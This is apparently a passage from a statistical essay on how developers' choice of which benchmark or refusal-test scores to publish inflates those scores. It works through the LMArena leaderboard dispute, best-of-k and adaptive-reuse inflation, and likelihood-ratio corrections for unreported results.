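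They then tested this on the live leaderboard by submitting the same checkpoint of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B twice, under two names, without telling the operator. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, each with a margin of error of roughly 20 points, and four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both serious candidates for release, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

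The 17-point gap between identical copies is about what chance would produce. If the margins are 95% intervals, each score has a standard error of nearly 11 points, and two such scores typically differ by about 12. Publishing the higher of the two would inflate the score by about 6 points on average. The 38-point gap between the larger models is harder to explain by chance, so the higher-scoring one was probably better liked.

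LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes most of this. LMArena objects that the simulated gain depends on a spread between variants that the researchers chose arbitrarily. It puts the actual boost from testing 50 variants at about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and argues that even this disappears because the site keeps collecting votes from new users after a model's release. It also points out that the intervals for the identical copies overlap, that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, and that any company may submit variants if there is capacity. By its count, it had tested nine pre-release models for Cohere since January 2025.

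*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from the operators, makes the more important criticism that the simulation mixes real differences between variants with random error in their scores. It argues that finding the better variant is part of what a benchmark is for, and that only the score gain due to random error is bias. The operators had made a similar argument in their first statement on X, reported by The Decoder, where they called pre-release testing a legitimate way to find the variant that users like best.

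The two sides' arithmetic is closer than their headline numbers. In their appendix, Singh and colleagues consider identical variants as a separate case and calculate an inflation of 17.7 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes each. They approximate m(k) by √(2 ln k), which is too high unless k is very large. The exact m(50) is 2.25, which gives about 14 points, not far from LMArena's 11. They also calculate that the best of 50 variants would lead by about 56 points if the variants' true scores had a standard deviation of 20 points. The exact m(50) gives a lead of about 47. The shrinkage factor is 0.91, so about 43 of those points would be real and 4 would be luck.

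LMArena is therefore right that most of the large simulated gain is not random error. But a real lead on the leaderboard can still mislead readers who compare companies. A company that tests 27 variants and releases the best has in effect tuned its model to the voters' tastes, which gives it an advantage over a rival that submitted only one. Singh and colleagues give some evidence that such tuning does not carry over to other tests. They trained three versions of a model with different shares of Arena data. As the share rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a related benchmark rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while its accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, went from 66.5% to 65.9%. LMArena replies that the related benchmark uses a fixed set of 500 prompts and an AI judge, so its results are weak evidence about the live site.

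The real part of the gain also disappears if the public gets a different model. In April 2025, LMArena said that Meta had entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick customised to optimise for human preference, and that Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena then added the downloadable version so that voters could rate it too.

The operator, now called Arena, has since tightened its rules. Companies may still test several variants, but under its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena marks the score of a model it tested before release as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. A company that wants a score listed before the full public release must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. Most safety tests lack this kind of correction. A developer runs a fixed list of requests and publishes the result in a system card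 without retesting the model, so any inflation remains in the published score.

### Tuning repeatedly against the same test

The best-of-k formula applies when a developer prepares all the candidates in advance and chooses once. But developers also test a model, change its training or instructions, test it again on the same requests, and keep the change if the score improves. Statisticians call this *adaptive reuse* of a test, because earlier results determine what the developer tries next.

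Suppose one checkpoint scores 92% partly because it happens to refuse several borderline requests on the list. The developer keeps it and trains the next version from it. The new version inherits much of that behaviour, so its score is inflated from the start, and it replaces the old version if it happens to refuse one or two more of those requests. The error the versions share no longer averages out to zero, because the developer has kept building on versions whose error was positive.

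The number of tries can then greatly understate how much luck can raise the score. Choosing once among 20 finished candidates has 20 possible outcomes. Twenty successive decisions to keep or discard a change have 2²⁰ possible outcomes, or about a million, because each decision leads to different later versions. No matter how the errors are correlated, the highest score among N equally good configurations exceeds the true rate by at most √(2 ln N) standard errors on average. For a million outcomes, that is about 5.3 standard errors, or 7.9 points on the 400-request test, compared with 2.8 points for one choice among 20. Few real projects would come near this limit, but it applies only if the developer learns nothing from the test except whether the score went up. A developer who reads the failed requests and trains on similar ones could exceed it.

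Hu and Tang measured how much this process inflates scores. They had language models rewrite their own instructions and scored the results on accuracy, so the amount of inflation may differ in safety tests. In the main experiment, small Qwen2.5 models (1.5 or 7 billion parameters) sorted questions by type, sorted messages from bank customers, or solved school mathematics problems. In each of 20 rounds, a model wrote up to four new versions of its instructions and tried them on a selection set of 16, 64 or 256 items. It adopted the best version if that beat the current one, and used the same items again in the next round. Hu and Tang then scored the final instructions on 600 separate items, which gave a nearly unbiased estimate of accuracy. They registered the plan beforehand and repeated each set-up with eight random seeds.

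The table shows how many points the final score on the selection set exceeded accuracy on the separate items.

| Model and task | 16 items | 64 items | 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, question types | 17.3 | 8.0 | 1.4 |
| 7B, question types | 16.6 | 5.4 | 1.3 |
| 1.5B, bank messages | 13.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 1.5B, mathematics | 19.6 | 12.2 | 4.9 |

On the bank messages with 16 items, the models' selection scores rose by 12.5 points over the 20 rounds, while their accuracy on the separate items fell by 0.6 points. Someone who saw only the selection scores would have thought the models were improving steadily.

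The inflation grew over successive rounds. After subtracting any luck in the starting instructions' score, it averaged 7.6 points with 16 items in the first three rounds and 13.6 in the second ten rounds. With 256 items it rose from zero to 1.7 points. The first round comes closest to a single choice from a fixed set, and the theory did well there on average. Hu and Tang extended the best-of-k model to allow for the rule that a version must beat the current one to be adopted. The extended model predicted that the first adopted versions would overstate their improvement by 9.0 points with 16 items and 3.8 with 64, and the actual averages were 9.1 and 3.2. Predictions for individual set-ups were often wrong by several points.

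In later rounds, each adopted version added less inflation than the same model predicts for fresh items. Hu and Tang suggest that a lucky current version is hard to beat, which slows the process, though they did not isolate the cause. Total inflation stayed well below the theoretical ceiling. On the mathematics task, where accuracy was about 63%, the three gaps in the table were 1.6 to 2.0 standard errors. A single choice among 80 equally good candidates with independent errors would give about 2.4. If the mathematics result carried over to the 400-request refusal test, the inflation would be roughly 2.4 to 3 points, but that is a long extrapolation from small models solving school problems.

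Scores were still inflated with newer models and better starting instructions. In the four runs planned for each task, Qwen3.5-4B began with competent instructions and 16 items. The reported gains were 12.5 points on question types and 14.1 on bank messages, but real accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points. The same happened with GEPA, a widely used program that improves prompts automatically. With 16 items, its reported gain on bank messages was 18.8 points, but the real gain was 1.2. GEPA's developers report accuracy on separate test sets, so their published results do not have this flaw.

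Splitting the selection set gave only limited protection. In one variation, the model chose its best new version on half of the items and adopted it only if it also beat the current version on the other half. But the two halves stayed the same every round, so the model was soon tuning to the second half as well. With 16 items, the final scores were still between 10.2 and 17.5 points too high, depending on the model and task.

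### What shrinkage and an independent audit corrected

Hu and Tang also compared ways to correct a model's report of its own improvement. In 151 runs with 16 selection items, the real gain averaged 6.2 points, but the reported gain was on average 10.8 points higher. Shrinking each adopted version's lead over the others in its round cut the average error to 0.7 points and required no extra testing.

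That average combines large errors in both directions. Under the basic rule of adopting any improvement, the error in the corrected gain ranged from −8.5 to +5.8 points across models and tasks. The method shrank the gains too much on the question-type task, where the first rewrites brought large real gains, and too little on the other two tasks. A shrinkage factor is calculated from differences between candidates, so it cannot correct for luck from earlier rounds that they all share.

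The researchers eliminated the average error with an independent audit. They scored the starting and current instructions on 64 items that had not been used in any selection. This took 128 extra answers, a tenth of the number used for selection. The typical error of a single estimate (the root mean square) fell from 15.5 points to 5.7, compared with 10.7 for shrinkage.

A small audit is still noisy. When the selection set had 256 items, the reported score was typically off by 4.7 points and the 64-item audit by 6.7, so the biased score was usually closer to the truth. The same trade-off applies to a refusal test. At a true rate of 90%, 64 fresh requests give a standard error of 3.75 points, which is larger than the 2.8 points of inflation from picking the best of 20. A developer would need to audit several hundred requests to detect inflation of that size.

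## Calculating the likelihood when other results are unreported

If an evaluator plans one 400-request test and publishes the result regardless, a score of 93% favours a true refusal rate of 93% over one of 90% by 7.4 to 1. If 93% was instead the highest of ten independent scores and the evaluator kept the other nine private, it favours the lower rate by about 56 to 1. Subtracting the average inflation for the best of ten scores, which is 2.3 points, and treating the remaining 90.7% as the result of an ordinary test also favours the lower rate, but by only about 3 to 1.

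The shortcut fails because it ignores what is known about the unreported scores. If 93% was the best of ten scores, the other nine were no higher, which is far more probable if the true rate is 90% than if it is 93%.

### Deriving the formula

The calculation uses two functions of a single score. The density f(x) is the height of the bell curve at x and measures how probable scores close to x are. The cumulative distribution function F(x) is the probability that a score is x or lower.

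Take k configurations that all have the same true rate and independent errors. For one particular configuration to come top with a score near x, it must score near x, which has density f(x), and each of the other k − 1 must score x or lower, which has probability F(x)^(k−1). Any of the k configurations could be the one on top, so the density of the best score is

k · f(x) · F(x)^(k−1)

This density is also the slope of F(x)^k, the probability that all k scores are at or below x. The economics paper *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) starts from F(x)^k to analyse evidence that an interested party has selected, such as the exam questions a candidate chooses to answer.

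To compare two true rates, divide one density by the other. With the subscript 1 for the higher rate and 0 for the lower,

likelihood ratio = [f₁(x) / f₀(x)] × [F₁(x) / F₀(x)]^(k−1)

The factor k appears in both densities and cancels. The first bracket is the ratio for a single planned test. The second is always below one because a model with a higher refusal rate is less likely to score x or lower. Each additional unpublished score therefore weakens the case for the higher rate. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2017), a set of slides for an earlier version of their work, gives the ratio in this form.

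The formula assumes that the evaluator would have published the best score whatever its value, and that the reader knows both this rule and k. It also assumes one shared true rate, which fits repeat runs of one checkpoint on one prompt variant and is a fair approximation for checkpoints that barely differ.

### A published 93% as the best of several scores

The 400-request test has a standard error of 1.5 points, so each unpublished score had a 50% chance of being 93% or lower if the true rate is 93%, and a 97.7% chance if the true rate is 90%. Each unpublished score therefore multiplies the likelihood ratio by 0.5/0.977, or 0.512. The last column of the table gives the published score that would favour neither rate.

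| Scores taken (k) | Multiplier from the unpublished scores | Likelihood ratio for 93% over 90% | Neutral score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7.4 | 91.5% |
| 2 | 0.51 | 3.8 | 92.3% |
| 3 | 0.26 | 1.9 | 92.7% |
| 4 | 0.13 | 1.0 | 93.0% |
| 5 | 0.069 | 0.5 | 93.2% |
| 10 | 0.0024 | 0.02 | 93.8% |
| 20 | 0.000003 | 0.00002 | 94.4% |

A score of 93% that is the best of four tries no longer supports the claim that the model refuses 93% of harmful requests, and if it is the best of five or more, it counts against the claim. A reader who began with even odds should give the 93% rate a probability of 88% after one planned test, 34% after the best of five and less than 2% after the best of ten.

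A score of exactly 93% can be evidence against a true rate of 93% if it is the best of ten. If a model's true rate is 93%, its best score in ten tests would average 95.3%, and the chance that nine given scores all come out at 93% or lower is 1 in 512, the same as nine heads in a row. If the true rate is 90%, the best of ten averages 92.3%, and nine given scores all stay at or below 93% about 81% of the time. A best score of 93% is therefore much more likely if the true rate is 90%.

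Subtracting the average inflation was not enough because the best of ten scores also varies less than a single score. Its standard deviation is about 0.9 points instead of 1.5, and it rarely falls far below its average. A result 2.3 points below the value expected under the higher rate is therefore moderately unusual for a single score but very unusual for the best of ten.

The table compares only two rates, so a ratio of 0.02 does not show that 90% is the true rate. A best-of-ten score of 93% is most likely when the true rate is about 90.9%. The table also uses the normal approximation with the same standard error at both rates. Exact binomial calculations give a ratio of about 1.1 instead of 1.0 for four scores and still 0.02 for ten.

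### Why a known number of tries need not weaken the evidence

Di Tillio and colleagues prove that, when errors are normal and k is known, the best of k scores helps a decision-maker more than a single random score does, and that the advantage grows with k.

Suppose a regulator must decide between the two rates and sets the cutoff at the neutral score. With one planned test and a cutoff of 91.5%, the regulator passes a 90% model 15.9% of the time and fails a 93% model equally often. With the best of 20 independent scores and a cutoff of 94.4%, those errors fall to 3.6% and 1.8%, because the best score varies less than a single score while the two hypotheses are still three points apart.

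The comparison is between two published scores, and the developer of the second has done twenty times as much testing. Publishing all 20 scores would be better still, because their average would have a standard error of a third of a point. The result also depends on how the errors are distributed. Di Tillio and colleagues show that selection hurts the decision-maker if the errors follow an exponential distribution, which produces extreme high values more often than a normal distribution does. With a Gumbel distribution, which lies between the two, selection raises every score by a fixed amount and makes no difference to someone who allows for it. Refusal scores are averages over hundreds of requests and cannot exceed 100%, so their errors are closer to normal.

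A regulator who doesn't know about the selection would keep the cutoff at 91.5%. If the published score is the best of 20, a 90% model then passes 97% of the time. If it is the best of two, false passes rise from 15.9% to 29.2% and false failures fall from 15.9% to 2.5%, so their sum stays at 31.7%. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2018) prove in *Strategic Sample Selection*, a draft of the same paper, that these changes cancel exactly for any symmetric error distribution if the decision-maker starts out indifferent between accepting and rejecting. They also find that someone who strongly favours rejection at the start can gain from selection even when unaware of it, but a reader cannot count on being in that position.

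### When the scores share part of their error

All the figures so far assume that the checkpoints' errors are independent. When checkpoints answer the same requests and share part of their error, the unpublished scores carry less information. If the true rate is 93% and the list of requests happens to be hard, it would not be surprising for all twenty checkpoints to score 93% or lower.

To allow for this, fix the shared error at some value s. The remaining errors are independent, so the best-of-k formula applies to them, and the likelihood is the average over the possible values of s:

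average over s of k · f(x | s) · F(x | s)^(k−1)

At a score correlation of 0.7, the shared error has a standard deviation of 1.25 points, and each configuration's own error has a standard deviation of 0.82 points. The likelihoods must be averaged separately for each true rate before dividing, because averaging the likelihood ratios would give the wrong answer. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) uses the same method to calculate how often the best of k related models would beat a rival by luck.

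Numerical integration gives the following ratios for a published 93%.

| Score correlation | Best of 5 | Best of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.51 | 0.00002 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 0.37 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 0.95 |
| 0.9 | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 7.4 | 7.4 |

At a correlation of 0.7, a best-of-20 score of 93% is almost neutral between true rates of 90% and 93%, because it is midway between the average best-of-20 scores those rates would produce, 91.5% and 94.5%. At a correlation of 1, all the configurations get the same score, so the other nineteen add nothing and the ratio returns to 7.4. As Yang and Chen point out, the scores contain no information about k in that case, but k doesn't affect the ratio.

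A reader therefore needs the correlation for the score that the developer published. Yang and Chen measured correlations between five fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. They used capability tests, so the numbers may not carry over to refusals. When they pooled all the questions, the correlation between versions was 0.90. It was only 0.46 for the headline score, which gave equal weight to MMLU, with 14,042 questions, and GSM8K, a mathematics test with 1,319. The headline correlation was lower because the versions agreed much less on GSM8K, which contributed 91% of the random error in the headline score.

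The correlation also depended on how random error was defined. Yang and Chen got 0.46 when they redrew individual questions within each test, and 0.92 when they redrew whole MMLU subjects instead. In the refusal example, the best of 20 would give a likelihood ratio of about 0.3 with a correlation of 0.46 and about 2.7 with 0.92, so the choice changes which hypothesis the result favours. Safety developers face the same choice when a test covers several policy areas. They should redraw requests within each area if they want to know how the model handles those particular areas, and redraw the areas as well if they are treating them as examples of harmful requests in general.

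Developers also commonly average tests of different sizes in safety reports. If a developer gives equal weight to a jailbreak test with 400 prompts and a refusal test with 4,000, and the failure rates are similar, about ten-elevenths of the random error in the average comes from the jailbreak test. The correlation between checkpoints on the refusal test would then be a poor guide to the correlation between their average scores.

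Yang and Chen studied a model's lead over a named rival, which affects what counts as shared error. If both models answer the same questions, an easy list raises both scores, and its effect cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. A claim that a model refuses 93% of harmful requests involves no such subtraction, so the whole effect of an easy list stays in the score. The same candidate set can therefore need different calculations for "our model refuses more than theirs" and "our model refuses 93%".

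### When the reader does not know how many scores there were

A reader who does not know k can give each possible value a weight, according to how probable it seemed before the score came out, and add up the likelihoods:

sum over k of weight(k) · k · f(x) · F(x)^(k−1)

Suppose a reader thinks the developer is equally likely to have run one planned test or to have published the best result from 20 tests with independent errors. The table gives the probability density, per percentage point, of a published score at 93%.

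| Reporting history | True rate 93% | True rate 90% |
|---|---|---|
| One planned score | 0.266 | 0.036 |
| Best of 20 | 0.00001 | 0.465 |
| Equal-weight average | 0.133 | 0.250 |

The likelihood ratio is 0.133/0.250, or about 0.5. This is well below 3.7, the average of the separate ratios for k = 1 and k = 20. The two true rates imply different numbers of tests. If the rate is 93%, the developer almost certainly ran one test, because the best of 20 would have been higher. If the rate is 90%, there is a 93% chance that the developer ran 20, because a single test seldom produces a score that high. The ratio in effect compares a 93% model tested once with a 90% model tested 20 times.

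When k is known to be 20, the factor k cancels in the ratio because it multiplies the likelihood of both rates by 20. It no longer cancels in the weighted sum, where it multiplies the best-of-20 term by 20 and the single-test term by 1. The best-of-20 term has a factor of 20 because any of the twenty configurations could have landed near 93% and come out on top. Leaving the factor out would give a ratio of about 4.5 in favour of the higher rate, when the evidence slightly favours the lower one.

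A reader who thinks there is only a 10% chance that the published score is the best of 20 results, and a 90% chance that it comes from a single planned test, should use a likelihood ratio of 3.0 instead of 7.4. Again, correlation between the results reduces the effect of selection. If each possibility has a 50% chance and the correlation is 0.7, the ratio is 2.1.

Uncertainty about k can also make a better score weaker evidence. When k is known and errors are normal, a higher published score is always stronger evidence for the higher rate. Di Tillio and colleagues warn that this can fail when k is uncertain, and that some results may then be "too good to be true". In the example with equal weights, a published score of 91.5% gives a ratio of 0.57, but 92.4% gives only 0.42. Between those scores, each extra tenth of a point is stronger evidence that the developer ran 20 tests than that the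 model is good. Above 92.4% the ratio rises again, reaching 0.91 at 93.6%.

In the 2018 draft, Di Tillio and colleagues calculate how this uncertainty affects a decision-maker when k is equally likely to be one or two. With normally distributed errors, the decision-maker does worse than someone who learns k, but often better than someone who sees a single random score. The exception is a decision-maker who strongly favoured acceptance from the start. The loss comes from not knowing k, so a developer could remove it by publishing k.

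The example uses the same weights for both true rates. But a team whose model refuses 90% of requests may have more reason to keep testing than a team whose model refuses 93%, and the weights should then differ between the two rates. If a reader were sure that teams with the better model test once and teams with the worse one publish the best of 20, the ratio would be 0.266/0.465, or about 0.6. When the weights differ, a reader could learn something about the true rate from the number of tries, k, even before seeing a score.

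### When the developer publishes the top few scores

Some developers might publish more than one result while still leaving out the worst. If they publish the n highest of k scores, the joint density has the same structure as before. Di Tillio and colleagues give it as

[k! / (k − n)!] · f(x₁) · f(x₂) ⋯ f(xₙ) · F(xₙ)^(k−n)

where xₙ is the lowest published score. Each published score contributes its own density, and each of the k − n unpublished scores contributes the probability of being no higher than xₙ. The factor in square brackets counts the ways to assign configurations to the published places, and it cancels if k is known. The likelihood ratio is the product of the single-test ratios, multiplied by [F₁(xₙ)/F₀(xₙ)]^(k−n).

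Suppose a developer runs ten independent tests and publishes only the best three scores, 93.0%, 92.5% and 92.0%. If only these three tests had been planned and run, the likelihood ratios comparing a true rate of 93% with one of 90% would be 7.4, 3.8 and 1.9, for a combined ratio of about 55 to 1 in favor of 93%. But the other seven scores were all 92.0% or lower. The chance of each test scoring that low is about 25% if the true rate is 93% and 91% if it is 90%. Including these seven results reduces the combined ratio to 0.007, or more than 140 to 1 in favor of 90%.

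The three scores together are stronger evidence against a high refusal rate than the 93% alone, for which the ratio was 0.018, even though they look like consistent support for one. The second and third scores lower the highest value the unpublished scores could have from 93% to 92%, and a model with a 93% refusal rate would be unlikely to produce so many results below that. The exponent k − n shrinks as the developer publishes more scores. When all ten are public, it is zero, and a reader can multiply the ratios for the individual scores.

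### Deciding which true rate the hypothesis is about

When configurations really differ, "the true refusal rate" can mean more than one thing. Someone judging a training method might want the average rate across all the checkpoints it produced, while a user wants the rate of the checkpoint the company released. Yang and Chen instead test the hypothesis that none of the provider's variants truly beats a named rival. Rejecting it shows that at least one variant is better, but not necessarily the one the provider submitted.

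The average is the simplest case. The best-of-k formula still applies, but f and F must describe the total spread of the scores. In the earlier example, the scores had a standard deviation of 1.80 points, compared with 1 point for the true rates. A published 93% then favours an average of 93% over one of 90% by 4.0 to 1 if it comes from one checkpoint picked at random. If it is the best of ten, the ratio falls to about 0.01 to 1, which is as strong a reversal as before.

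The result can be very different for the released checkpoint alone. Suppose the reader already knows that the developer's checkpoints average 90%, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and asks whether this checkpoint's true refusal rate is 93% or 90%. Its score has density f₁(x) under the first hypothesis and f₀(x) under the second. The probability that the other checkpoints all scored 93% or lower depends on their true rates, not on this checkpoint's, so it is the same under both hypotheses and cancels. If the errors are independent, the likelihood ratio is 7.4, whether the developer tested one checkpoint or 20.

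The score still doesn't show that the checkpoint probably refuses 93%. In a family with an average of 90% and a standard deviation of 1 point, a rate of 93% is three standard deviations above the average, and the starting odds against it are 90 to 1. The score reduces those odds to about 12 to 1. With the shrinkage factor of 0.31, the checkpoint's expected true rate is 90.9% for any value of k.

Dawid pointed out that when a laboratory tests several similar drugs and takes one further, a Bayesian's conclusion about that drug is the same whether it was picked in advance or because it scored highest. Statisticians have found this hard to accept. *A Note Concerning a Selection "Paradox" of Dawid's* (Senn, 2008) illustrates it with 1,000 simulated experiments on ten drugs each. Senn looked at a randomly picked drug in half of the experiments and at the drug with the highest measured effect in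 the other half. The highest-scoring drugs had higher measurements, but the relation between measured and true effect was almost the same. Each extra unit of measured effect went with 0.19 units of true effect for the randomly picked drugs and 0.20 for the highest-scoring ones, and the theoretical value was 0.2 for both.

Senn explains that the calculation treats the population of drugs as known. The statistician therefore learns nothing about it from the nine other measurements, and they do not affect the estimate for the tenth drug. Real laboratories seldom have this knowledge. Drugs based on the same chemical structure may all be strong or all be weak, and the laboratory does not know which beforehand. When Senn added an unknown average for the whole class, the two groups no longer gave the same relation, and the number of drugs and their average result both affected the estimate for the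 best one.

How much the other drugs' results affect the estimate for the best drug depends on how alike the drugs are. In one of Senn's numerical examples, the best drug has a measured effect of 3 and the others average 1. Considered alone, the best drug has an expected true effect of 2. If all drugs in the class have the same true effect, the estimate falls to 1.6 with one other drug and to about 1.0 with 99 others. If the drugs differ enough, the estimate can rise slightly above 2. Senn calls this dependence on prior assumptions disturbing because a single experiment may give little evidence about which assumption is right.

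Checkpoints from one training run resemble drugs from one class, and an outside reader does not usually know their average refusal rate. Suppose the reader thinks the average is equally likely to be 90% or 93%, again with a standard deviation of 1 point between checkpoints. If the developer picked one checkpoint at random, tested it and got 93%, the checkpoint's expected true rate is 92.6%. If 93% was the highest of 20 scores with independent errors, the average is almost certainly 90%, and the released checkpoint's expected true rate is 90.9%. The reader needs to know k, the number of checkpoints tested, to choose between these estimates, even though the question concerns only one checkpoint.

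Shared errors also make the other scores relevant again, which can favour the released checkpoint. Suppose again that a reader knows the family average is 90%, but that the score correlation is 0.7. If an easy list of requests had raised the published score much, some of the other nineteen checkpoints would probably have scored above 93% too. None did, so probably the list was not that easy and more of the checkpoint's lead over the family average is real. The likelihood ratio for this checkpoint refusing 93% rather than 90% of requests then rises from 7.4 to about 96, which changes the starting odds from 90 to 1 against to nearly even.

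## When selection can be ignored and when it cannot

A reader can sometimes ignore how the developer chose the published score. Whether that is safe depends on the reporting rule, the hypotheses and what the reader already knows. For example, twenty unpublished scores can reverse the evidence about a family of checkpoints, but they can leave the evidence about the released checkpoint unchanged if the reader already knows the family's average and the errors are independent.

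### When the reporting rule cancels

A report reaches the reader in two steps. First the model gets a score x, and then the reporting rule publishes that score rather than another one, or none. The probability of the report combines the two:

f(x) · r(x)

Here f(x) is the density of the score, as before, and r(x) is the probability that the rule publishes this score once it has come out at x. Both can depend on the model's true refusal rate. Comparing a higher rate (subscript 1) with a lower one (subscript 0) gives

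likelihood ratio = [f₁(x) / f₀(x)] × [r₁(x) / r₀(x)]

If r(x) is the same under both hypotheses, the second bracket equals one and the selection rule doesn't affect the comparison. Selection is then *ignorable*, and the reader can treat the score as a single planned test result. Otherwise it is *informative selection*, and leaving out the rule changes the comparison. When a developer publishes the best of k scores, r(x) is the chance that the other k − 1 scores were no higher, F(x)^(k−1). That chance is smaller for a better model, so the comparison has to include the rule.

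A selection rule can depend heavily on the score and still cancel out when comparing possible true rates. For example, if a developer always publishes a score of 93% but publishes a score of 91% only half the time, r(93%) is one whatever the true rate is.

A selection rule can also fail to cancel out of the likelihood ratio even if it doesn't depend on the score. Suppose a developer decides whether to publish after hearing from its red team, the employees who attack its model. It publishes 90% of the time if the true refusal rate is 93%, and 45% of the time if the rate is 90%. The fact that it published then doubles the likelihood ratio favoring a true rate of 93% over 90%, from 7.4 to 14.8 for a published score of 93%. Informative selection can therefore strengthen a developer's claim as well as weaken it.

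The condition comes from Rubin's *Inference and Missing Data* (1976), which sets out when a statistician may ignore the process that left gaps in a data set. Rubin gave two requirements for likelihood and Bayesian inference. First, the data must be missing at random, which means that the chance of a gap does not depend on the missing values, given the observed data. Second, the parameters of the process that causes the gaps must be distinct from the parameters under study, so that learning about one set reveals nothing about the other. The best-of-k rule breaks the first requirement, since scores go unpublished because they were lower, and the red-team example breaks the second.

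### Five ways to choose among ten scores

In this example, ten checkpoints have the same true refusal rate and independent errors. The developer runs the 400-request test on all ten, and the reader sees a score of 93%. The table shows how strongly that score supports a true rate of 93% over one of 90% under five rules.

| How the developer chose | r(x) | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Named the checkpoint before testing | 1 | 7.4 |
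| Drew a checkpoint by lot | 1/10 | 7.4 |
| Took the checkpoint with the best capability score | 1/10 | 7.4 |
| Took the checkpoint with the best safety score | F(x)⁹ | 0.02 |
| Published all ten scores | 1 | product of ten ratios |

If the developer picked the published score at random, the reader doesn't need to know what the nine unpublished scores were, or even that there were nine. A random pick from three hundred scores would be as reliable as a random pick from three.

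Naming the checkpoint in advance works equally well, as long as earlier safety results did not influence the choice. Anthropic used the final checkpoint for Opus 4.6's refusal scores, which resembles such a rule, but its earlier findings about excessive refusals had helped shape that checkpoint. This is a much weaker form of selection than picking the checkpoint with the highest refusal score, but the checkpoint was still not fully independent of earlier safety results.

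When all ten scores are public, their average determines whether the evidence favors 93% or 90%. An average of 91.5% favors neither, even if the best score was 94%. Full publication protects only those who read all the scores. If a journalist quotes only the highest, the article's readers are seeing a best-of-ten score and need the fourth row of the table to interpret it.

Choosing by capability is the most useful rule in practice, because a developer has to release some checkpoint and will usually want a capable one. This selection can be ignored here because the ten checkpoints have the same refusal rate and because coding questions and harmful requests are different items, so luck on one test is independent of luck on the other.

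Checkpoints can differ in their true refusal rates, and more capable ones may refuse less. Suppose these rates have a standard deviation of 1 point and a correlation of −0.5 with capability. With a precise capability test, the most capable of ten checkpoints would then refuse about 0.8 points less than the average checkpoint. Its refusal score would still be an unbiased measurement of its own rate, which is what users care about, but it would understate the average for the training method. A reader who knew about the correlation should expect a slightly lower refusal rate from the chosen checkpoint even before seeing its score.

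Many teams presumably weigh capability and safety together. If the ten checkpoints are equally good and the developer gives equal weight to capability and safety scores, each measured in units of its own spread, the chosen checkpoint's safety score is inflated by 1.6 points on average. That is about 70% of the 2.3 points from choosing by safety alone, even though safety gets only half the weight.

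### Publishing only a score that passes

Some developers might publish a score only if it is good enough. For example, a developer might set a pass mark of 92% on the 400-request test and publish a score of 93%.

In the simplest case, the reader, such as a regulator who ordered the test, knows that the developer ran exactly one test, and the reader would notice if no result appeared. A score of 93% was certain to be published whether the true rate was 93% or 90%, so the publication rule cancels out of the ratio, which stays at 7.4.

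The 92% pass mark matters only when no score appears. A model with a 93% refusal rate scores below 92% about 25% of the time, and a model with a 90% rate does so 91% of the time. A missing score is therefore 3.6 times as likely if the rate is 90% as if it is 93%. Statisticians call a value *censored* if they know only that it lies in some range, and *Missing at random, likelihood ignorability and model completeness* (Lu and Copas, 2004) extends Rubin's condition to such data. A regulator who approves the model when a score appears and rejects it otherwise will approve a 90% model 9% of the time and reject a 93% model 25% of the time. If every score were public, both error rates would be 16%, so the regulator loses little accuracy overall.

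The same published 93% can have a correct likelihood ratio but a misleading error bar. If the true rate is 90% and the developer publishes only scores of 92% or more, every published score is too high by luck, and the usual 95% interval around it contains the true rate only 73% of the time. For statements about how often a method would be right over many repetitions, Rubin replaces the requirement of distinct parameters with the requirement that the observed data be "observed at random". A pass mark, such as the 92% here, violates that requirement.

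Now suppose that only passing scores ever come to the reader's notice. The developer might keep retesting the checkpoint on fresh requests until it passes, and never mention the failures. The reader would have seen a passing score eventually under either hypothesis, so the fact that the model passed is no longer evidence. All that remains is where the score falls among passing scores, and its density is

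f(x) / (probability of passing)

A single test passes with probability 74.8% if the true rate is 93% and 9.1% if it is 90%. The likelihood ratio becomes 7.4 × 0.091/0.748, or about 0.9 (an exact binomial calculation gives about 1.2), so a published 93% barely helps to tell the two rates apart. Passing scores average 93.6% for the better model and 92.7% for the worse one, and 93% lies between them. The true rate that makes this report most probable is about 91.4%.

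Retesting does less damage if the developer reports how many attempts it made. A score of 93% on the first attempt has a ratio of 7.4. On the second attempt the ratio falls to 2.1, because the reader knows that the model has already failed once, and on the third it falls to 0.6.

Partial honesty helps too. Andrews and Kasy (2017), in *Supplement to the paper Identification of and correction for publication bias*, derive the formula for any publication rule. They were studying academic journals, which tend to favour striking results. The density of a published result x is

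p(x) · f(x) / (average of p over all possible results)

where p(x) is the probability that a result of x gets published. Multiplying every p(x) by the same number changes nothing, so only relative chances matter. If a failing score is one-fifth as likely to be published as a passing one, the ratio for a published 93% rises from 0.9 to 2.5. If it is half as likely, the ratio is 4.6.

### One model tested many times, or many models tested once

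Correcting for a pass mark can be a mistake. Consider 200 models from different developers, half with a refusal rate of 93% and half with a rate of 90%. Each takes the test once, and only passing scores are published. About 75 of the better models and 9 of the worse ones pass. A reader who sees a published score of 93% for one of these models should put the odds at 7.4 to 1 that it is one of the better ones, the same odds as if there had been no pass mark.

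The reason is that the pass mark has already removed most of the worse models. Among the published models, the odds are 8.2 to 1 before anyone looks at the scores. Multiplying by the corrected ratio of 0.9 gives 7.4 to 1. Applying the correction to the odds for all 200 models would ignore the pass mark's effect on which models were published.

Retesting one model until it passes removes nothing. The starting odds remain even, and the published 93% moves them only to 0.9 to 1.

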